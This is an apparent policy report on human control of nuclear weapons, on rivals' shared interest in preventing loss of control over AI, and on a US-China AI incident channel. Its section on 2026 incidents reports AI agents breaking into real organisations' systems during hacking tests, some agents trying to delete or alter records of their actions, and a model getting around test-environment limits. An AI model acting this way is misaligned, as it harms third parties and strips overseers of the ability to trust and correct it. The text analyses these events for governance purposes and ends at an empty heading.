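At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so without a norm framework, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint. Britain and France had already promised this and more. Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not made this commitment, although India has come close. The agreement between Biden and Xi also covers only one step in the long process from sensor to launch.

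### How the 2024 statement came about

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions, whether the decision was to start or stop using nuclear weapons, according to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*.

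The United States then tried to bring in other countries. The first version of its Political Declaration, from February 2023, included the nuclear promise, but the version that other states endorsed that November omitted it, presumably because most of those states have no nuclear weapons.

China was reluctant for at least a year to match the Western promise on AI and nuclear weapons. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, newspapers reported that the two leaders might agree to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they agreed only to hold talks about AI. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise, and talks in Geneva that month produced no joint statement. In July China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the Blueprint, which repeated the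 Western nuclear wording almost exactly. China has not explained its reluctance, but it has long avoided discussing its arsenal with the United States, which has a much larger one.

The two governments published separate accounts of the Lima meeting and signed nothing. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The American sentence is in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI itself. It also affirms only a need, whereas the three Western governments had said what they would do.

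The readout also says that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China had used that phrase in its 2021 position paper, so it probably helped with the drafting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at a White House briefing that the two countries had never made such a statement. He called it an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to WUTC (2024), an American public radio station.

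American law has since moved a little in the same direction. The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. The statement carries no penalty. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill, which would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

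The American commitment survived the change of president. In October 2025 the Trump administration joined Britain and France in restating the 2022 promise, almost unchanged, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the UN. China has been less consistent. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control called for human control over "relevant weapon systems", the phrase it had used in 2021, rather than over nuclear weapons specifically. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. Nuclear weapons are presumably "relevant", so this may be a smaller retreat than it appears, but Beijing passed up an obvious chance to repeat what Xi had agreed a year earlier.

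### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the order. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Officers judge whether the attack is real. Commanders then brief the president and present options that planners prepared in advance. If the president chooses one, the order goes to crews in silos, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before carrying it out.

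AI could play a part at every step. The table compares what the 2024 wording and the wider 2022 promise cover. Neither text defines its terms, so several entries are interpretations.

| Step | What AI could do | 2024 wording (US and China) | 2022 wording (US, Britain and France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Interpret satellite and radar data | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Target selection | Find missile launchers, draft strike plans | Not covered | Probably covered |
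| Decision support | Summarise the situation, rank the options | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Decision to use | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Covered |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Route messages, check that they are genuine | Unclear | Covered |
| Delivery vehicle | Steer a missile or torpedo to its target | Not covered | Unclear |
| Attack on the other side's command network | Find and exploit flaws in its software | Not covered | Not covered |

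Suppose an AI system generates a warning of 200 incoming missiles, ranks three responses and recommends the largest. The president has six minutes to decide and no other source of information, and approves the recommendation. This complies with the 2024 wording because a person made the decision. The 2022 wording would also have required some human control over the warning and the ranking, because both informed the decision. But a government could argue that neither was "critical", or that an officer watching a screen counted as "involvement".

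The risks depend on how a nuclear force uses AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington, where more than 60 people from government, industry and research discussed these risks. It lists eight possible uses, from weapons research and maintenance to planning, communications and launch. Participants thought research might be among the less risky uses, while decision support could be extremely risky. One panellist valued the slowness of the current process because it leaves time for diplomacy. The 2024 statement does not cover decision support, so a government could comply with it while using AI to remove most of that time.

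Delivery vehicles raise a different problem, because a weapon may travel a long way after people decide to use it. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel for days. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate said that Russia had tested it in the autumn of 2025. A person would presumably order the launch, but software would handle everything on the way.

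Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Saalman points out that the United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear decisions but only of "human judgement" over conventional force, so it is unclear which standard applies to these missiles. China has the same difficulty with its DF-26, which can also carry either warhead. Saalman's survey includes the DF-26 among the systems in which China has built AI-related functions such as precision guidance.

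The biggest gap in both texts is attacks on command networks, because both cover a state's control over its own weapons. A government could keep people in charge of every step on its own side and still send an AI agent into the network its rival's leaders need to control their weapons. If those leaders fear losing contact with their forces, they may rely more on automation or give local commanders more freedom to launch.

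### More AI in nuclear forces

The US and Chinese armed forces kept adding AI while their governments agreed on a principle. Saalman finds signs of it in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. In the United States, the signs are mostly in maintenance, testing, planning and stockpile management. The national laboratories there, including the nuclear weapons laboratories, use OpenAI's models. None of this breaks the 2024 statement. Saalman relies on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. These can show that a bomber has AI on board, but they rarely show what the software would do on a nuclear mission.

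It is also hard to say where human control would apply in China, which publishes much less about its command system than the United States does. Saalman cites an American study concluding that, in a nuclear campaign, orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units, bypassing regional commands. If that is right, a few people at the top would exercise all the control that matters, and the quality of the information on their screens would be especially important.

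Some Chinese scholars welcome AI in nuclear warning systems. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers do not trust one another. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. American officials make similar arguments. China and the United States therefore agree on more than the 2024 statement suggests, but that includes agreeing that AI belongs in their warning systems.

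### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Russia's nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has made no specific commitment about AI. It also reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Once someone activates it, Perimeter monitors for signs of nuclear explosions and checks whether it can still reach the high command. If it can't, the authority to launch passes to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

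India's doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its civilian political leaders. In February 2026, Saalman found that Indian officials were unwilling to discuss AI in nuclear forces, let alone make commitments, and left the subject mainly to retired officers and academics. In October, the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to what Biden and Xi agreed, though a speech by a visiting politician carries less weight than a statement by a head of government.

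Pakistan has not made a comparable statement about nuclear weapons, but it has endorsed the 2026 summit document, which includes a general principle of human responsibility. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily say who would control them.

North Korea is the most worrying case. Its 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This probably means that officers have standing orders, not that a computer would launch the missiles. Even so, it shows that a government can have a reason to take the final decision out of its leader's hands, because the threat of automatic retaliation could deter an enemy from trying to kill the leader first.

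### The UN resolution

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a general rule. The General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

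The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes well beyond the 2024 statement. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over entire command, control and communications systems, not just over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies saying that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments how they put the policies into practice. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for 2026. Like similar resolutions, this one is not binding, and Mexico stressed that it created no new body and needed no money.

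The resolution quotes the Biden-Xi statement with approval and calls on other countries to make similar ones, but China abstained and the United States voted against it.

The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not say enough about the benefits of AI, although one paragraph does mention how AI could help with disarmament. In the same speech, the three restated their own promise of human control. Several countries without nuclear weapons made the same complaint about the text, which suggests that it was more than an excuse. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia and Switzerland voted in favour but also wanted more about the opportunities. Switzerland added that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

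Russia's delegate called the resolution premature because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Without agreed terms, he said, any commitment would be "speculative". He also said that such sensitive talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and as part of a wider discussion of strategic stability.

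Mennesson and Harjani report that China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan's two complaints were in tension. It wanted the text to cover risks beyond those in command systems, but also to recognise that nuclear powers differ in how they run these systems and how much they disclose. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it.

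The other UN meetings on nuclear weapons have achieved less. At the opening of the NPT review conference in spring 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised AI and said that humanity must never give up control over nuclear weapons, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026). The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, and so without a commitment on AI, although its president had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement.

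At a meeting in December 2026, the 75 members of a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons completely, called on the nine nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. None of the nine attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

### Could the commitment go further?

One way to widen the 2024 statement is for more countries to repeat it. Of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, only Russia has not accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A joint statement by the five would meet Russia's demand that nuclear powers discuss the matter among themselves. It would not meet the demand for agreed definitions, though the 2024 statement was made without them.

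The five have issued a joint statement before, declaring on 3 January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and its leaders have repeatedly made nuclear threats since. A joint statement on AI therefore looks possible if relations improve, but the precedent gives little reason to expect it to have much effect in a war.

India and Pakistan might find it easier to deal with each other directly. They have already agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of those facilities every year since 1992. A joint statement on human control would fit that practice. Israel and North Korea are much less likely to join any agreement, because Israel will not discuss its nuclear weapons and North Korea uses the threat of automatic retaliation.

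Another way is to cover more of the chain. China could accept the 2022 wording, which extends to information and execution. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a ban on AI in early warning, since both see benefits there. They might be more willing to promise that an officer will check any AI alarm against an independent source, since each already has good reason to do this on its own. A promise not to hack one another's nuclear command networks would fill the largest gap, but a state would have to reveal which networks those are.

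Most of the options listed by the Federation of American Scientists are steps the United States could take by itself, without an agreement with Beijing. They include clear limits on AI in launch-related functions and a special testing programme for nuclear systems. The Federation also favours starting with less dangerous uses, such as maintenance, while keeping the same tools from gradually spreading into more sensitive ones. American negotiators could learn from these steps which limits are practical.

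Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project in November to look for measures that China, different American administrations and other nuclear powers could all accept. It argues that AI in nuclear forces may be a more promising subject for agreement than other uses of AI or other nuclear questions. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and the centre doubts that Cold War arms control can work for three large nuclear powers. But concern about AI has already led to modest progress.

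Perry World House disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. It argues that the relevant speed is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is much slower. It also notes that many standards and tests for AI come from private companies and are partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The argument about speed is convincing for large systems such as early-warning networks, which take years to replace, but weaker for chatbots, which a staff officer can start using in an afternoon.

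### Did the statement cost anything?

Sceptics can argue that Biden and Xi gave up nothing, because few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. Perry World House says governments have found a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own "relatively easy to disavow", but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Nobody can check Biden and Xi's promise, so it is weak evidence of what either government will do.

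It is odd, though, that China took a year or more to agree to the statement if it had nothing to lose by agreeing. China may have been withholding agreement to get something in return. It may also have seen a disadvantage in discussing nuclear weapons with the United States at all, having broken off talks on them only four months earlier. Either way, the disadvantage was diplomatic, and agreeing did not limit what China's forces could do.

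Some states may want to delegate a launch because they fear that an enemy could destroy their leadership in a first strike. Russia's Perimeter system and the North Korean law come from that fear. AI that finds hidden command posts and mobile launchers faster would add to it. A public promise not to automate the launch decision could matter more in ten years than it did in 2024, but Russia and North Korea, which have come closest to automatic retaliation, have not made one.

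There is some evidence that the statement led to further talks. It gave Mexico agreed wording to quote, and it is one reason researchers now see the subject as promising. There is less evidence from Washington and Beijing. About a year after Lima, China went back to its older wording and abstained on the UN resolution. The two governments reached an understanding on military decisions in general in November 2026, but that was two years after Lima and under another American president, so it is hard to know how much the earlier statement helped. Saalman suggests that talks should move from principles to particular uses of AI, because public sources describe these about equally well for both countries. If China explained what its officers must do when an AI system reports an incoming missile, the United States would learn more than it did from the sentence agreed in Lima.

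## Do rivals share an interest in preventing loss of control over AI?

Biden and Xi agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They did not address what happens if software stops following people's decisions, whether in a weapon or in one of the very capable AI models that companies now build. Rivals share an interest in preventing this, because an uncontrolled system can hurt its owner as well as the owner's enemy. In 2026 several American companies found that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and officials in Washington and Beijing now talk about the risk. But both governments also want to lead in AI, and the shared interest may be too weak to slow either down.

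### Two meanings of loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators do not intend and cannot promptly correct or stop. In debates about military AI, people use the phrase to mean two rather different things.

One form of loss of control is a fielded military system that acts outside its orders. Suppose a navy sends twenty uncrewed boats to patrol a strait. A faulty update makes them treat fishing vessels as hostile, and jamming has cut the radio link, so officers cannot recall them. The boats could kill many people, but they have fuel for only two days and carry only a few missiles each. The navy also knows roughly where they are and could sink them.

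The other is a highly capable AI system that escapes the control of the state or company that built it. It might copy itself onto computers its owner does not run, so that switching off the original machines would not stop it. In the extreme case, it is better than people at almost everything and nobody can stop it. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay, argues that such a system would differ from any existing weapon because it would pursue its own objectives, while international security rests on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons.

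Some AI systems are both fielded military systems and software that can move from one computer to another. One example is an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps) that an army uses to break into enemy networks.

### Why the owner is at risk too

If China's missiles become more accurate, China gains and the United States loses, so the two have opposite interests. A system that no longer follows orders is different because it may damage its owner's ships, allies or economy. Ordinary software has already done this. In 2017, malware known as NotPetya, which the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

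Rivals can share an interest in preventing loss of control over AI and still each have an incentive to risk it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rivals can each gain 5 points by fielding a new system before they finish testing it. Each system fielded early has a 10% chance of a serious loss of control, in which case each state would lose 40 points. A state's expected loss from its own system is 4 points, which is less than the 5 it gains, so both states field their systems early. But each also faces an expected loss of 4 points from the other's system, and ends up with 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. Both would have done better by waiting, which would have left them at 0.

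If the owner would lose 60 points in the accident, its expected loss would be 6, and it would wait whatever its rival did. A danger to both sides therefore leads the owner to hold back only if its own losses would be large enough. Even if they wouldn't be, each state has a reason to want its rival's systems to be safe, and perhaps to help make them safe.

The most extreme scenario is an uncontrollable superintelligence. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, argues that no nation could survive one, so all states share the danger. If rival governments believed this, they would not need much persuading to cooperate, but the evidence so far comes from much smaller accidents.

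### AI agents that entered outside systems

The clearest evidence comes from AI companies' tests of how well their models can hack. The models are supposed to attack practice targets, but in several tests in 2026 they entered real organisations' systems.

In the largest known case, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. They had already hacked some of OpenAI's internal systems, and some of the agents tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. OpenAI and two outside research firms each published findings on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call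 decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported.

After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. Two of those organisations had not noticed, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. Separately, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model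 internet access on purpose.

Meta confirmed a similar breach on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular, the outside company that ran the test, said it had made a mistake in the set-up and the model had not broken out of a sealed environment. The same mistake had given Anthropic's models access to the internet. On this view, the companies had an ordinary security problem and need only isolate their tests better.

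Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. One model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most re-runs of the same situation. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened and no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. It still thinks properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents.

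These were therefore mild cases of loss of control in its second meaning. The companies could have stopped their agents, but they either did not know what the agents were doing or did not think it serious enough. A government could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its models ran without their usual cyber safeguards during the tests. Both points are less reassuring for military use, because a cyber unit would give a model that kind of task and would presumably want those safeguards off.

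Chinese models have similar problems. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July intrusion by an American model because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

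### What China says

China's cyberspace regulator has treated loss of control as a serious possibility since 2024. A safety framework issued under its guidance that September did not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and included "preventing loss of control" as a principle. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, The Straits Times reports. Under these guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The 2026 framework mentions AI's growing ability to deceive, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

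Xi himself told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to ensure this, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). When China's top leader repeats this point, Chinese officials can more easily discuss it with Americans. But the phrase "under human control" does not specify which people should have control or what they must be able to do. In the July speech, Xi also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, which Mint interprets as aimed at American limits on chip exports.

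A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models, the most capable ones, already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay may still reflect only the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down.

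Other Chinese officials have different priorities. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about the dangers of AI without mentioning human extinction. According to Thorbecke in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations undermining social stability, and next about cyberthreats. So the Chinese government accepts that AI could escape control, but this is probably not its most urgent worry.

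### What the United States says

The American position is less clear because Trump and his officials emphasise different things. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said talks with China would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

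Trump has been much less keen on rules. According to VOA, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, but jacquesthibs records that on 20 November, the day after he met Xi, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails".

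These statements are compatible if Trump objects mainly to an international body with power over American companies. Without creating such a body, two governments could swap testing methods or warn each other of accidents through the direct channel they plan. But if "anything to control" AI also covers limits that Washington and Beijing agree between themselves, they could do little more than exchange information. The record so far fits the first reading slightly better, because the administration has rejected UN bodies but agreed to talk to China.

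### Russia, India and the scientists

Russia and India focus on weapons in their main statements on military AI and say little there about developers losing control of their models. In 2023, however, India joined the United States, China and other governments in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. The declaration mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Russia did not take part in the summit.

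Russia and India have a practical reason to care about loss of control. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so a model that escapes could harm Russia or India even though neither government had any say in its development. The breach in Australia shows that distance and good relations with Washington offer little protection. But Russia and India have no leading AI companies of their own, so they have less to offer in an exchange on how to control such models.

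American and Chinese scientists have gone further than their governments. In a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, they warned that the risks from misuse and loss of control could greatly increase as AI approaches or passes human intelligence, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In the same statement, they proposed "red lines", including one against AI that copies itself without human approval. The scientists cannot commit their governments, but officials can use their wording as a starting point.

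### How much do the two countries already agree on?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed and judged how closely the two sides agreed. Agreement was strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information.

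The paper found only some Chinese concern about losing control of AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades oversight, and much more discussion of this in American documents. The documents were collected in April 2024, five months before China published its first framework with a loss-of-control scenario, so Chinese documents probably discuss the risk more now. Much of the American material came from an order by President Biden that Trump has since cancelled.

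They recommend several separate conversations. Governments would discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Technical bodies would discuss reliability and adversarial testing, but only for commercial products. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI. Excluding military matters makes the technical talks easier to start. The participants would therefore not discuss the boats in the strait, although some of what they learned about reliability would apply to those boats.

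In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a similar division from the Chinese side. Each country would first mark out the areas too sensitive for cooperation and then stop expanding them. The two could work together outside those areas, for example on safety principles and good practice. Xiao also wants them to discuss how to maintain human control, and cites the Biden-Xi statement as a precedent.

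### What could rivals safely share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer. It considers whether joint work would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets or give the rival an opening to do harm. It argues that rivals could more easily cooperate on methods for verifying claims about AI, and on shared protocols and good practice, than on shared infrastructure or methods of evaluating models.

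The table applies their questions to three military examples. It treats the first two questions as one, because both concern better capabilities.

| Subject | Could it reveal secrets? | Could it improve the rival's systems? | Could it open a way to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Yes, if they show what defeats a system | Yes, if they include ways to get more out of a model | Yes, if one side gains access to the other's test equipment |
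| Definition of an incident | Hardly | Hardly | Slightly, if one side writes it to suit itself |
| Means of shutting down a weapon | Yes, if they include design details | Somewhat, because a controllable weapon is more useful | Yes, if the rival learns how to send the stop command |

Sharing **test methods** carries the most varied risks. Testers try to draw out a model's full abilities to find the worst it can do, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues cite asking a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and is now built into some models. Tests of a model's hacking ability can also reveal which weaknesses a government worries about. Two navies could still agree that everyone should test uncrewed boats with the radio link cut. They would keep the results secret, because a boat's failures under jamming would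 show an enemy how to beat it.

**A definition of an incident** is much safer, because both sides can write it from what they already know. They might agree, for example, that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into another country's government network counts as an incident even if it does no damage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies often shape standards in their own favour. A government could try to define incidents so that its rival's accidents count and its own do not, which would be annoying but would not make anyone's weapons more dangerous.

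**Means of shutting down a weapon** have a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly benefited from avoiding an accidental detonation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. The equivalent for the boats might be a rule that a boat stops and makes its weapons safe if it loses contact for an hour. Both navies could also discuss general ways to check that a stop command is genuine, since a good method stays secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They could not share the secret codes, because an enemy could then switch off the whole fleet.

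Even the shared rule has a drawback, because a navy that knows the enemy's boats stop after an hour without contact has an extra reason to jam them. Each side might therefore reveal that its boats have such a rule but keep the time limit secret.

Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks of cooperation and did not try to measure its benefits. The safest subjects for cooperation may also be the least useful. A shared definition of an incident would not prevent a loss of control. A very good test might, but governments are more likely to keep it secret.

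### Objections

One objection is that each side may think only the other will lose control. Some Chinese experts doubt that a computer program could overpower a state that can cut an entire city's electricity, according to a New York Times report summarised by Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site. Many people in China's technology industry also suspect that American companies spread fear to slow their Chinese competitors. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, argues that Anthropic's warnings deserve attention but should not become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

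A government can cut the power only to computers within its reach, and only after somebody notices the problem. In the 2026 incidents, agents entered other organisations' systems and some of the victims did not notice. Kimi K3 also makes it harder to argue that only American models get past their limits. A government that is overconfident in its own controls may listen poorly to a rival, but it still has a reason to help one it considers careless. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) calls for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information.

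A second objection is that safety know-how may improve weapons. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training models on human feedback made them both safer and more capable. A drone that reliably follows its orders likewise causes fewer accidents and is a better weapon. Safer systems can even lead a state to take more risk. In the numerical example, a state that stood to lose 60 points from an accident waited to field its system, because its expected loss of 6 points was more than the 5 it would gain. If its rival gave it a method that cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, its expected loss would fall to 3 points and it would field the system early. The rival's own expected loss would then rise from zero to 2 points.

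This is a good argument against sharing everything, but it matters less if the other state was going to field its system anyway. In the original example, where the owner would lose 40 points in an accident, the same method would halve the rival's expected loss from 4 to 2. Ordinary military systems seem closer to this case, since the United States and China are both already adding AI to their forces quickly. Sharing could do real harm if a government was holding back a much more powerful system out of fear.

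The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that a state that fears losing the race may understand the danger and accept it. Mint reports that Chinese engineers believe they are months or more behind American companies, and that China will not slow down while the United States moves ahead. Trump has promised to keep the American lead. According to VOA, former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Each government has little reason to stop first if it expects the other to continue.

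Much of the useful work, however, does not require anyone to stop. A navy can add a reliable recall command without giving up its boats, and defining an incident requires almost no sacrifice. Some precautions also help a state compete, because commanders are reluctant to use equipment that might attack their own side. The shared interest is therefore strong enough to support cooperation on fielded weapons and on accidents like those of 2026, where precautions are easy to accept. It is much less likely to persuade either country to delay a more powerful model, even though losing control of such a model would be far more dangerous. Both governments would have to believe that the danger to themselves outweighed the advantage of building it first, and neither currently acts as if it believes this.

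## Would an AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing work?

A channel for telling each other about accidents is the least demanding precaution two rivals can share. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, but they have apparently not settled who will staff it or what counts as an incident. Similar lines between Washington and Moscow suggest that it could help when an accident unfolds over hours and the country whose system was involved knows what happened. It could do little about a clash that lasts seconds, and it would fail if Chinese officials had to wait for their leaders' permission before dealing with a message.

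### What the two governments agreed

The agreement grew out of trade talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry counted it as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the two had agreed on an emergency line and wanted to discuss runaway AI agents and non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong business report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (信報財經新聞).

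Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two arrangements but calls the technology AI. Neither account defines an incident or says whether the channel covers the armed forces.

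The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). There may therefore be two channels, and nobody has explained which one an officer should use if an uncrewed boat malfunctions near the Chinese coast.

One advantage of attaching the AI channel to the trade talks is that Bessent and He meet often and both governments want those meetings to continue. But neither man has a staff that watches military networks at night. The trade truce also runs only until 10 January 2027, and China has broken off other talks in protest, including the nuclear talks in 2024. If the channel closed whenever trade talks collapsed, it would be unavailable when an accident was most dangerous.

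The channel does not limit either country's AI or include verification. A War on the Rocks article therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. This makes it easier to agree on but easier to abandon. The article warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself and distract from their practical benefits.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

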